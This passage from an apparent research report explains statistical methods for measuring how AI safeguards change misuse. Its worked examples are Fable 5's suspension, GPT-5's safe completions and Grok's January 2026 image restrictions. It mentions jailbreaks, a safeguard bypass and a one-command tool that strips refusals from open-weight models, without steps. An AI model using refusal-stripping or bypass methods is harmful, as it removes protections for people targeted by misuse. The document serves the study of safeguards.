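where both differences are between products that the instrument affected and products that it didn't. Suppose the affected products help with 30 percent of harmful requests and have 12 cases of misuse per million users, while the others help with 40 percent and have 15 cases. Each percentage point of extra compliance then adds 0.3 cases per million. If the instrument also reduced misuse in some other way that accounts for two of the three prevented cases, the true figure is only 0.1.

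The US government's order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is one candidate. The decision came from outside Anthropic and led to the stricter filter Fable 5 had when it returned. The order did not cover other developers' models, so those models could serve as the comparison group.

But the order fails as an instrument, partly because it affected misuse in other ways. While both models were suspended, some users may have settled on other products. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, warned in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* that people respond to a ban by finding ways around it. The order also drew attention to the model's hacking abilities. And it wasn't independent of how easily people could misuse Fable 5, because a bypass of the model's safeguards had prompted it, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's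 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

A second candidate is a free tool, released in late 2025, that removes an open-weight model's refusals with a single command. It does nothing else, and its developer had no connection with most of the models it was used on, so it might affect misuse only by weakening safeguards. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 newly stripped models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release and about 338 a month afterwards.

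This tool has the opposite weakness. It greatly increased the number of stripped models, but may hardly have changed whether a misuser could get one, since nearly 2,000 were already available. Growth in the number of new applications using uncensored models began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before the tool's release, and 10a Labs links that growth to easier installation through Ollama. If the instrument barely changes the protection that misusers encounter, the denominator in the formula is close to zero, and a small unrelated change in misuse can produce a huge apparent effect. Researchers would also need a group of models that the tool couldn't strip, and those would probably differ in size or design from the models it could.

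The waiting list for Mythos might work better. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but says that high demand is currently causing delays. If the length of the delay depends mostly on luck, approved applicants who are still waiting would be a good comparison group for those who already have access. Anthropic could ensure this randomness by processing equally qualified applications in random order. Because vetted professionals misuse the model so little, such a study would mainly show how much legitimate security work the filters prevent, which would still be useful for judging the filters' drawbacks.

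### The nearest existing studies

No published study appears to compare misuse rates across language models while adjusting for these confounders. The closest precedent may be *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a collection of one million conversations between real users and a range of models. An automatic filter tended to flag content from open models without safety measures more often than content from closed models. But users of different models may have wanted different things, and flagged content isn't always misuse, since it can include fiction or an offensive joke.

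The same paper also reports a test that removes the difference in users. Several models received prompts from 50 jailbreak conversations, five from each of ten models. Llama-2 and Claude resisted best, while Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models without safety training, were more vulnerable. Holding the requests constant makes this a much fairer comparison of the models, but it can only estimate the request effect. A site could make the same kind of comparison with ordinary conversations by assigning models to visitors at random, though this would still not show what people did with the answers.

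Studies of image and video models have looked more at actual products. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models made for harmful services, notes that earlier research mostly covered particular kinds of harmful model and individual platforms. *Monet* examines the models on offer across several hosting sites and how they spread, but it doesn't estimate how safeguards change the rate of misuse.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) is closer in subject, since it argues that companies' choices shape how people misuse video models. A search from May 2026 found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face with names containing terms often associated with sexual images of children or of people who hadn't consented. According to the paper, these terms aren't a clear sign of what a model is for. The search left out Tensor.art because that site is actively moderated, so the count doesn't include the strict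 platform that a comparison would need.

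## Comparing the same product before and after a change

A product's users, price and reputation usually change slowly, while its developer can alter its safeguards in a day. Comparing the product shortly before and after such a change therefore removes many of the differences that distort comparisons between models. The comparison can still mislead if something else changed at about the same time.

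### From two averages to a trend

The simplest estimate subtracts average misuse before the change from average misuse after it:

effect = M(after) − M(before).

Suppose that recorded cases average 50 a week in the ten weeks before a developer tightens a safeguard and 30 a week in the ten weeks after. The estimated effect is −20 cases a week, which is right only if cases would have kept averaging 50 without the change. But if cases were already falling by 2 every week, from 59 in the first week to 21 in the twentieth, the averages would be 50 and 30 even if the change had no effect.

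Changes in detection cause the same problem. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. They think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but concede better detection may have contributed.

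An interrupted time series deals with trends by using every week's figure instead of two averages. The researcher fits a line to the weeks before the change and measures how far the later weeks depart from it:

Y(t) = a + b × t + c × P(t) + d × P(t) × (t − t₀) + error.

Y(t) is the number of cases in week t, t₀ is the week of the change, and P(t) is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The slope before the change is b, the jump at the change is c, and the change in slope afterwards is d. In the example of the steady fall, b is −2 and c and d are zero, so the method correctly finds no effect.

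A before-and-after comparison works if the earlier trend would have continued and nothing else affected misuse when the product changed. Researchers can test the first condition by repeating the estimate as if the change had happened in an earlier "placebo" week. If 5 of 40 placebo weeks show a fall as large as the real one, the real fall is weak evidence that the change reduced misuse. To check for other causes, researchers can look at types of misuse that the change should not have affected. If a new filter covers only hacking but fraud falls just as much, something else probably reduced both.

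The date of the change can also be uncertain. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied an AI feature on a petition website and dated its interrupted time series from the start of A/B testing, in which some users get a new version and others keep the old one. The full launch came about six months after the end of the period before the feature. AI developers also test new models on some users first. If researchers date the change from the public launch, they count some users of the new version as users of the old one, which usually makes the effect look smaller.

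### Difference-in-differences

A second product, whose safeguards stayed the same, can show what would have happened without the change.

| Cases per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed product | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| Comparison product | 40 | 36 | −4 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is

effect = (30 − 50) − (36 − 40) = −16.

Misuse of the comparison product fell by 4 cases without any new safeguard, so the method assumes that misuse of the changed product would also have fallen by 4, to 46, without the change. It actually fell to 30, which is 16 fewer cases.

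Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Researchers have to decide whether they expect both products to change by the same number of cases or by the same percentage. Cases in the comparison product fell by 10 percent, and the same percentage fall in the changed product would have left 45 cases, for an effect of −15. The choice makes little difference here but a large one when the products differ in size. If cases in the comparison product had fallen from 400 to 360, subtraction would leave only 10 expected cases in the changed product, and the safeguard would appear to have added 20. The percentage method would still give −15.

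The estimate is also subject to chance. If each figure in the table came from a single week and the cases were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about −40 to +8, so the safeguard might have had no effect. With ten-week averages instead, the interval would be about −24 to −8.

With many products or communities, researchers usually estimate the effect with a regression:

Y(i, t) = α(i) + γ(t) + β × Treated(i) × After(t) + error.

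The term α(i) accounts for permanent differences between the units, γ(t) accounts for whatever affects all of them on a given day, and β is the effect. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) used this equation to study how AI Overviews, the AI summaries in Google's search results, affected the discussion site Reddit. Google's ordinary results included Reddit communities with adult content but the summaries did not, so those communities could serve as the comparison group. The estimated effect on comments was about 12 percent of the affected communities' earlier average.

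Researchers can make a similar comparison within one product when its safeguards change. If a developer changes a filter for hacking requests, they can compare the product's use for hacking with its use for fraud, since the price, the publicity and most of the investigators are the same for both. They should first check that the two kinds of misuse rose and fell together for several months before the change. If they compare with another company's product instead, they should also check whether refused users moved there, because that would raise the other product's count and exaggerate the effect.

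### Several dates, or a weighted comparison

A coincidence is much less likely to ruin a study of five developers who added similar filters in five different months than a study of a single date. If misuse of each product fell soon after its developer added the filter, no single outside event could explain all five declines. The Dutch study of car theft benefited from the same kind of staggered change.

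Researchers must assume that developers didn't time their safeguards according to where misuse was heading. They also have to choose comparison developers carefully. Suppose developer A tightened its safeguards in March and the effect is still growing, so its cases fall from 40 in April to 30 in May. Developer B tightened its safeguards in May, and its cases fall from 50 to 40 over the same period. Using A as the comparison gives B an estimated effect of −10 − (−10) = 0, although B's safeguards prevented ten cases. Researchers avoid this error by comparing each developer only with those that haven't changed their safeguards yet. They can then align the products by the date each one changed and check that the differences between them were stable in the preceding weeks.

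Sometimes only one product changes and no other product resembles it. A synthetic control combines several unchanged products, giving each a weight of at least zero, with weights that add up to 1. The researcher chooses the weights so that the mix follows the changed product as closely as possible before the change. If that product had 50 cases a week while two others had 20 and 60, weights of 25 and 75 percent would give

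0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 50.

If the other two products later have 24 and 56 cases, the mix has 48. If the changed product has 30 cases, the estimated effect of the change is 30 − 48 = −18. In practice, the mix has to match many weeks of data from before the change, including the rises and falls, before anyone should trust it as a counterfactual.

To judge whether such a gap could be due to chance, researchers repeat the procedure for each unchanged product as if it had been the one to change. With nine unchanged products, the changed one would have the largest of the ten gaps by chance one time in ten. Lowering that chance to one in twenty takes 19 unchanged products, and there are probably not that many AI developers with comparable records. Categories within one site are easier to find. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025)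 built its synthetic controls from other kinds of sexual content on the forums it studied.

### Age limits and national blocks

Some safeguards apply only on one side of a line. If a provider gives stricter filters to users under 18, researchers can compare people just below that age with people just above it:

effect = misuse rate just under 18 − misuse rate just over 18.

Comparing users just under and just over 18 may be the most convincing of these designs, because people born a few weeks apart should be very similar, so the comparison doesn't depend on a trend continuing. But it works only if nothing else relevant changes at 18 and users can't choose which side of the cutoff they fall on. Both conditions are doubtful here, since the law treats adults differently and teenagers can often enter a false date of birth. Warning signs would include an unusual number of accounts with a stated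 age just over 18, a jump in misuse at 17 or 19 (where no rule changes), or a jump at 18 that predates the rule.

The method also discards nearly all the data. If 400,000 users on each side were within three months of the age cutoff, and 12 of the younger group and 20 of the older group misused the product, the difference of 8 cases would have a margin of error of about 11. Even a precise estimate would apply only to people aged about 18, who may respond to a refusal differently from an experienced fraudster.

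When a country blocks a product, researchers can compare that country with its neighbours before and after the block, although some users will get round the block with software that hides their location.

The US order of June 12, 2026 barred only foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it could have allowed a comparison between users who lost access and users who kept it. But Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time and suspended both models for everyone, which left no comparison group. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that the government's real goal had been to block use by everyone, including Americans.

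### Why changes come in bundles

All these methods estimate the combined effect of everything that changed on the chosen date, which is rarely safety training alone. New safety training is often released in a new model that also has new abilities.

Company policy can also cause changes to happen together. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which required extra safeguards. The model therefore launched with new safety training and a two-stage monitor on all its traffic. A fast classifier picks out anything related to biology, and a second model judges whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also bans users who seek help with biological weapons and may report extreme cases to the police.

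According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), systematic data on safeguards are scarce partly because models, safeguards and attackers' methods keep changing. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. Outsiders may therefore not even know which changes were bundled together.

Researchers can separate the effects of some of the parts that changed. GPT-5's biology monitor shouldn't affect fraud, so a fall in fraud after the launch could not be due to that monitor, though it could still be due to the model's other new features. Developers could separate the effects better by introducing the training and the filter a few weeks apart, or by keeping the old filter for a randomly chosen share of accounts. The effect of monitoring is the hardest to separate because monitoring also changes the detection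 rate.

### Tightening after a peak

Developers often tighten safeguards because they have just found misuse. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes operations the company disrupted over about eight months. In each case, the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The restrictions on Grok's image generation in January 2026 likewise followed a surge of sexualised images.

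Misuse tends to fall after an unusually bad week even if nobody does anything. If the long-run average is μ, this week's count is x, and ρ is the correlation between one week and the next, the expected count for next week is

μ + ρ × (x − μ).

If misuse averages 40 cases per period, peaks at 60, and has a correlation of 0.3 between successive periods, the expected count after the peak is 46. A developer who tightened a safeguard at the peak would therefore see misuse fall by 14 cases on average, or 23 percent, even if the safeguard had no effect. Comparing the product with another one wouldn't reveal the error unless the other product had a similar peak.

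Researchers can compare the weeks after the change with the average from well before the peak. They can also check how quickly earlier peaks faded when the developer did not respond. If earlier peaks took two months to fade and this one ended in three days, the safeguard probably helped.

A before-and-after comparison can also underestimate a safeguard's effect. If a new jailbreak is spreading quickly, misuse might have doubled without the change. If the count stays level instead, the safeguard could have prevented half of the misuse that would otherwise have occurred. Researchers therefore need to know why the developer acted when it did, which company announcements don't always explain.

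### Safe completions in GPT-5

The best-documented change in safety training with a known date is OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. OpenAI had trained o3, the predecessor of GPT-5 Thinking, to either comply with a request or refuse it. It trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which are answers as helpful as the safety policy allows. For example, someone who asks how car thieves work can get a broad overview of well-known methods, but not instructions.

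Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking on the same ChatGPT prompts, and did the same with their two experimental models, which were meant to differ only in safety training. In a separate test with 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five people judged each pair of answers.

| Measure | From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking | From refusals to safe completions in the experimental pair |
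|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to malicious prompts, graded by AI | Up 10 points | About the same |
| Safe answers to dual-use prompts, graded by AI | Up 9 points | Improved |
| Answers that people judged safe | From 85% to 90% | From 87% to 90% |
| Answers that people judged clearly unsafe | Down 50% | Down 33% |

On dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, the experimental pair suggests that the new training itself helped. On openly malicious prompts, the released models differ by 10 points but the experimental pair hardly differs, so much of that improvement may have come from GPT-5's other changes. Safe completions might also work better in a more capable model, as Yuan and colleagues suggest, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. On malicious prompts about illicit activity, which are probably the closest to actual misuse, the experimental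 model with the new training did slightly worse than the one without it.

GPT-5 Thinking's remaining unsafe answers were milder than o3's. In a test on 620 biology prompts, graders rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. A study that measured only how often the models gave unsafe answers would not detect this improvement.

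These results are request effects and don't describe what happened to everyone who used ChatGPT. In the same launch, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a faster version of GPT-5, and an automatic router chose between that version and GPT-5 Thinking.

In OpenAI's own tests of that second replacement, the fast version was significantly safer than GPT-4o on illicit requests but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers considered the sexual exploitation failures minor. The two models resisted jailbreaks about equally well.

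The CCDH, which also ran the earlier test of ten chatbots, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on subjects such as suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. GPT-5 gave harmful content in 63 of 120 responses and did worse than GPT-4o, according to Futurism. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) reports that the group concluded safe completions prevent unsafe answers less well than refusals did. Harm to oneself isn't misuse as defined here, and this comparison isolates the effect of the training no better than one between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. But it shows that the launch can appear to improve or worsen safety depending on the subject and the older model chosen for comparison.

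To estimate the product effect, researchers would need weekly counts of conversations in which ChatGPT gave harmful help, for several months on each side of August 7. The counts should come from random samples assessed by one fixed grader, and be broken down by subject and model. The researchers would also need similar counts from a product that didn't change. No one appears to have published such data. The usable period after the launch is also short, because OpenAI updated the default model again on October 3. That update reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent and may have affected other answers.

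OpenAI has measured how a model change affected sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, by taking random samples of responses from live A/B tests. The fast version of GPT-5 was sycophantic 69 percent less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less often among paying users. Its sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations was 64 percent lower than GPT-4o's, so the offline test predicted the live result fairly well.

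The same method could measure help with harmful requests. If the company is assigning the two versions at random anyway, counting the harm from each leaves no user less protected. But an offline test might predict misuse less well than it predicts sycophancy, because people who want harmful help try again after a refusal, while few people work hard to get flattery.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

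Fable 5 changed several times on known dates in its first two months, but the changes to its safeguards coincided with changes to its price and to who could use it.

| Date in 2026 | Safeguards | Access and other changes |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with filters for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities | Included in paid subscriptions; storage of traffic for 30 days begins |
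| June 12 | – | Suspended for everyone |
| July 1 | New filter against the reported bypass | Included in most subscriptions for up to half the weekly usage limit |
| After July 7 | – | Subscribers need usage credits |
| August 7 | Looser biology filter | Opus 5 has by now replaced Opus 4.8 as the model that answers diverted requests |

The product may have changed even during the three days before the suspension. On June 11, Anthropic added a note to the model's system card that refers to the "initial version" of its safeguards for AI development work, which suggests that the company had already revised them.

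The announced change on July 1 was a new filter, so a before-and-after comparison would not measure the effect of safety training. It would also be unlikely to detect a fall in careless misuse. At launch, Anthropic reported that one outside partner had sent Fable 5 harmful hacking requests as single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and that the model had complied with none of them. A new filter can't lower a compliance rate of zero. The filter might have stopped persistent attackers, but three days is too short to count them. Even if Anthropic normally detected a case every other day, about 22 percent of three-day periods would have none. The first days after a launch are also unusual because curious users and security researchers are testing the model.

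The suspension looks more promising, since it lasted nearly three weeks and affected everyone at once. If Fable 5 had contributed noticeably to cyberattacks, their number might have fallen while the model was offline and risen after July 1. But this comparison would measure the effect of the whole product rather than of its safeguards. Attackers also had alternatives, and Katie Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models. She offers no counts, but her claim is plausible because Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it was suspended.

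Moussouris also writes that the order pressured every US developer to adopt overly sensitive safeguards. If competitors did tighten their safeguards, misuse of their products would have fallen too, and a difference-in-differences estimate that used those products as the comparison group would understate the filter's effect. Chinese models would avoid that problem, but outsiders know even less about how people misuse them.

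A better design would compare hacking misuse with biology misuse within Fable 5. Anthropic tightened the hacking filter on July 1 and loosened the biology filter on August 7, so each subject could serve as the comparison for the other. Changes in price and publicity would affect both, though not necessarily equally. The study would need daily counts of attempted and successful misuse in each subject, both for Fable 5 and for the models that answer its diverted requests. It would also need the detection rate for each subject.

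Anthropic hasn't published such counts. In its September threat report, it found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos models, and the only misuse it describes on them is one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Even if the report covered every case, we couldn't tell whether the new filter made a difference, because there were no hacking cases before or after July 1. Guru and colleagues analysed data detailed enough for this kind of comparison, but the data end in March 2026, before Fable 5 existed.

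The company's totals of banned accounts can't replace this comparison because they cover all models and all violations. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans for January to June 2026, about ten times the 1.1 million that Anthropic (2025) reported for the second half of 2024. The later period ends the day before Fable 5 returned. The mix of bans may also have changed, since the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 4 to 11 percent.

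Anthropic loosened the filter on August 7 because it was blocking too many harmless questions, not because misuse had peaked, so a return to normal is less of a concern than with most changes. But Anthropic tried to let through only requests it considered benign, such as questions about lab results and symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. If biological misuse stayed the same after August 7, that would suggest that Anthropic had chosen its exceptions well, but it would not show that the remaining filter was unnecessary.

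## Grok's image restrictions of January 2026, worked through

In January 2026, after users had used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people on a huge scale, the social network X restricted Grok's image generation in several steps, each with a known date. Few changes to AI safeguards have left so much public data, because Grok posted its images on X, where anyone could sample them. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps its counts of misuse on Fable 5 private.

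### From the surge to the restrictions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and owns X. Users could mention Grok's account under someone's photo and ask for an altered version, which Grok would post as a public reply. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that making and sharing such an image used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photo, generating the image in private and then distributing it. On X, all four steps took place in a single public exchange.

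xAI rolled out the editing feature in December 2025, and requests to undress people increased during the month. On December 31, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from the analytics company Tweet Binder to count Grok's images for the New York Times. They found 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8. The daily average rose fourteenfold, from about 35,000 to 489,000, without any known change in the safeguards.

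The main dates come mostly from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by a Paris non-profit that tracked the episode.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 3 | Musk warns that people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as people who upload it |
| January 9 | X limits image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers |
| January 12 | Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opens an investigation into X |
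| January 14 | X announces technical measures to stop Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing |

The January 14 measures also applied to paying subscribers, according to DW. X also said it would stop all users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever doing so is illegal, but it didn't specify where that is. Some sources date the paywall to January 8 and the later announcement to January 15, probably because of time zones. A study based on daily counts would need the exact hours.

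### The measurements

The earliest large sample comes from AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), which collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted for 8,500 users between December 25 and January 1, without selecting for content. A Google model classified 53 percent of the images as showing people in minimal attire, and 81 percent of those people were women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. In a separate sample of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, nearly all were replies to someone else's post, so most of the people whose photos Grok altered had probably not asked for the edits.

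The CCDH, which also ran the test of ten chatbots, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 11 days ending January 8. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH classified 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period would have been sexualised. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. The sampling error on the 65 percent figure is less than one percentage point, but the total for images of children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes by the AI tools used in the classification could add more error to both estimates.

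Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images from January 1 to 7 and estimated that at least 41 percent were sexualised images of women. Bouchaud's figures imply that about 43 percent of images showed women in minimal attire, so the two analyses agree fairly well.

Estimates of the total agree less well. Fortune (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours, or 85 percent of Grok's output. Those figures imply a total of roughly 189,000 images a day, far below the average of 489,000 in the Tweet Binder data. Oh may have picked a quiet day, or one of the two collections may have been incomplete.

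AI Forensics then repeated its measurement and found that by January 13 and 14, fewer than 10 percent of images showed people in minimal attire. The brief doesn't give a sample size or the number of images Grok was posting by then. It does report that verified users made 22 percent of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards.

Fontana and colleagues studied a later period, from February 19 to March 27. They used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times and collected about 2.04 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which Grok seemed to have fulfilled a request for an intimate image of a real person. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041. Without the 57 cases in which users presented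 themselves as the person in the picture, the figure is 2.94 percent. Even if every conversation with a missing image had been abusive, the share would have been 5.8 percent.

These studies counted different things.

| Study | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | A person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
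| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | A sexualised image of a woman | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | January 13 to 14 | A person in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | An explicit request for an intimate image of a real person, which Grok fulfilled | 2.94–3.05% |

The studies in this table define misuse differently, so their figures don't show that it fell steadily from 65 to 3 percent. The CCDH would count an invented woman in a swimsuit, but Fontana and colleagues would not. Fontana and colleagues could count a real, fully dressed person whom Grok had moved into a suggestive pose, but AI Forensics would not. Fontana and colleagues write that they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell, because they have no data from before the restrictions. Only the two AI Forensics measurements appear to use the same definition, so any before-and-after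 estimate depends on them.

### From shares to numbers

A fall from 53 to 10 percent could correspond to very different numbers of images. Conger and colleagues write that the paywall significantly reduced Grok's output, but they don't say by how much. The table shows three possibilities for January 13 and 14. It assumes that 53 percent of images showed people in minimal attire both before and during the surge, or about 18,000 a day before it and 259,000 a day during it.

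| Total images a day on January 13–14 | In minimal attire, at 10% | Compared with the surge | Compared with before the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 489,000, as in the surge | 49,000 | −81% | +166% |
| 108,000, if only the verified users' 22% remained | 11,000 | −96% | −41% |
| 35,000, as before the surge | 3,500 | −99% | −81% |

On these assumptions, the number of such images fell by at least four fifths from the surge. Whether it fell below its late-December level depends on the missing total. The share before the surge is also uncertain, because Bouchaud's sample included the first two days of the surge. If Grok posted at its average surge rate on both, those two days accounted for about 80 percent of all images from the sample period.

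Even without totals, the shares show how images in minimal attire changed relative to Grok's other images. If s is the share in minimal attire, there are s / (1 − s) of them for every other image:

before: 0.53 / 0.47 = 1.13

after: 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11

The ratio fell by 90 percent. This is a difference-in-differences estimate in percentage terms, with Grok's other images as the comparison group. The paywall applied to both kinds of image, so its effect cancels out if subscribers request the same mix as everyone else. The parallel-trends assumption is doubtful, though, because the surge was largely about undressing people, and interest in that may have faded faster than interest in other images.

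### Other explanations for the fall

Chance is not a plausible explanation, because even if AI Forensics had sampled only 100 images in mid-January, the true share would very probably have been below 20 percent.

X might have deleted sexualised images faster, before AI Forensics could collect them. But deletion could explain the whole fall in the share only if X had removed about 90 percent of the images showing minimal attire, or nearly half of all the images Grok made. In the later study by Fontana and colleagues, only 2.8 percent of the image conversations had images missing for any reason. Deletion may have contributed in January, but probably not much.

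Fear of punishment can't have been enough on its own to stop the misuse either. French authorities opened an investigation on January 2 and Musk issued his warning the next day, but the misuse continued. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research group, searched X for abusive image requests during one hour on January 7. CIR's *Grok'd* reports more than 1,600, and the keyword search would have missed others.

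The national blocks probably mattered even less to the worldwide figure. Bouchaud found that most posts mentioning Grok were in English, followed by Spanish, Portuguese, French, Turkish and Japanese, so Malaysia and Indonesia are unlikely to have produced enough of Grok's images to explain such a large fall.

The paywall is a stronger candidate because it changed who could ask. Suppose that subscribers had always asked for less sexual material than other users. If 10 percent of their images had shown people in minimal attire, the share among everyone else, n, must satisfy

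0.22 × 0.10 + 0.78 × n = 0.53,

so n is 0.65. The paywall could then have produced the whole fall in the share without any change in how Grok answered. Such a large gap between subscribers and other users seems unlikely, but AI Forensics could check it. It knows which users were verified and what each image showed, so it could calculate the subscribers' share for late December. If that share was also around 50 percent, the change in users explains little of the fall.

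Subscribers may also have become more careful. CIR argues that billing details make paying users easier to identify and make it harder for them to return with new accounts after a ban. If so, the paywall would have reduced misuse by deterring subscribers as well as by excluding non-subscribers.

Fading attention is the hardest explanation to dismiss, since misuse tends to return to normal after a peak. To account for the whole fall, though, interest in sexualised images would have had to drop by 90 percent relative to other images within about a week of the paywall, which is fast but possible for an online fad. Grok's own behaviour also changed at some point, since Conger and colleagues report that it largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis after the January 14 announcement. But AI Forensics took its measurement before or around the announcement, so this change can explain the low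 share only if X introduced it before announcing it.

Grok still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, according to Conger and colleagues. If the AI model labelling the images didn't count those as minimal attire, part of the fall reflects a change of clothing rather than less misuse. The later data are consistent with this. Swimwear accounted for only 5.2 percent of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, while more than half involved other sexualised outfits.

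### What a daily series could add

Researchers could estimate the effect better with a daily count of sexualised images. Most of the data needed exist or once did. Tweet Binder recorded Grok's daily output, which peaked at nearly 600,000 images according to a chart caption in *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, a reprint of the New York Times article. The CCDH and the New York Times could divide their samples by day. The largest gap is from January 9 to February 18, when the only published share of sexualised images covers two days.

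To fill it, researchers could classify a random sample of 1,000 images from each day, using one definition throughout. That would give each day's share to within about three percentage points. Multiplying the share by the day's total gives S(t), the number of sexualised images on day t. An interrupted time series with two breaks would then be

log S(t) = a + b × t + c × P(t) + d × Q(t) + error,

where P(t) is 1 from the day of the paywall and Q(t) is 1 from the day X announced its technical measures. If c came out at −1.5, for example, the paywall would have reduced the images by 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78 percent.

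The difficulty is estimating b, the trend that would have continued without the restrictions. A line fitted through December and early January would rise steeply because of the jump on December 31, and researchers would credit the restrictions with preventing images that nobody would have made. A line fitted only to the surge would depend on about nine days of data. Researchers could study how quickly earlier fads on Grok's account faded, but the rate varies from fad to fad.

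Separating the effects of the two restrictions would also be difficult, since they came only five days apart. Daily data would help most if the share had dropped abruptly, because a fall from 50 to 10 percent overnight would suggest that X had changed Grok's behaviour that day. A gradual decline would fit fading interest better.

The results from February and March suggest that such a series would be noisy. Fontana and colleagues had about 1,350 image conversations a day. If every case were independent, chance would keep the daily share between about 2 and 4 percent on most days, but several days were above 4 percent and one was slightly above 6. A few heavy users probably account for some of this extra variation. The nine most active of the 839 people behind the confirmed cases made 20 percent of those cases. Because one busy person can change a day's figure, researchers should calculate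 their margins of error from the number of users.

Fontana and colleagues could also learn more from data they already have. They analysed only conversations in which Grok made an image, but they collected about two million others. Some of these presumably contain requests that Grok refused or ignored. Counting those requests would show how often the restricted Grok complied with real requests, although there would still be no comparable figure from before January.

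### Possible comparison groups

Grok's own website and app look like a natural comparison group because they come from the same company and, according to Conger and colleagues, the restrictions on X did not extend to them. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that people could still make images in the app without subscribing. AI Forensics found that the overwhelming majority of the 2,000 Grok conversations it examined contained nudity or sexual activity, and that they were far more explicit than what Grok's account had posted on X.

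But these conversations can't show a trend, because AI Forensics published no similar sample from before the restrictions. Most images made on the website and app are private, so outsiders can't count them. The restrictions may also have affected the comparison group. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* reports that Grok's website still removed clothing from photos in tests, but that some users complained of new limits. If xAI tightened the website too, comparing X with it would understate the effect of the restrictions on X.

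People moving from X to the website would cause the opposite error. Suppose the restrictions cut misuse on X from 100 cases to 20, but 30 of the missing cases reappear on the website, where misuse rises from 50 to 80. Difference-in-differences gives −80 − 30 = −110. The true product effect on X is −80, and the net effect across both is −50.

Belanger (2026), in *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing*, reported on January 9 that people could still edit images for free elsewhere on X. Images made that way don't appear as posts by Grok's account, so the public counts don't include them.

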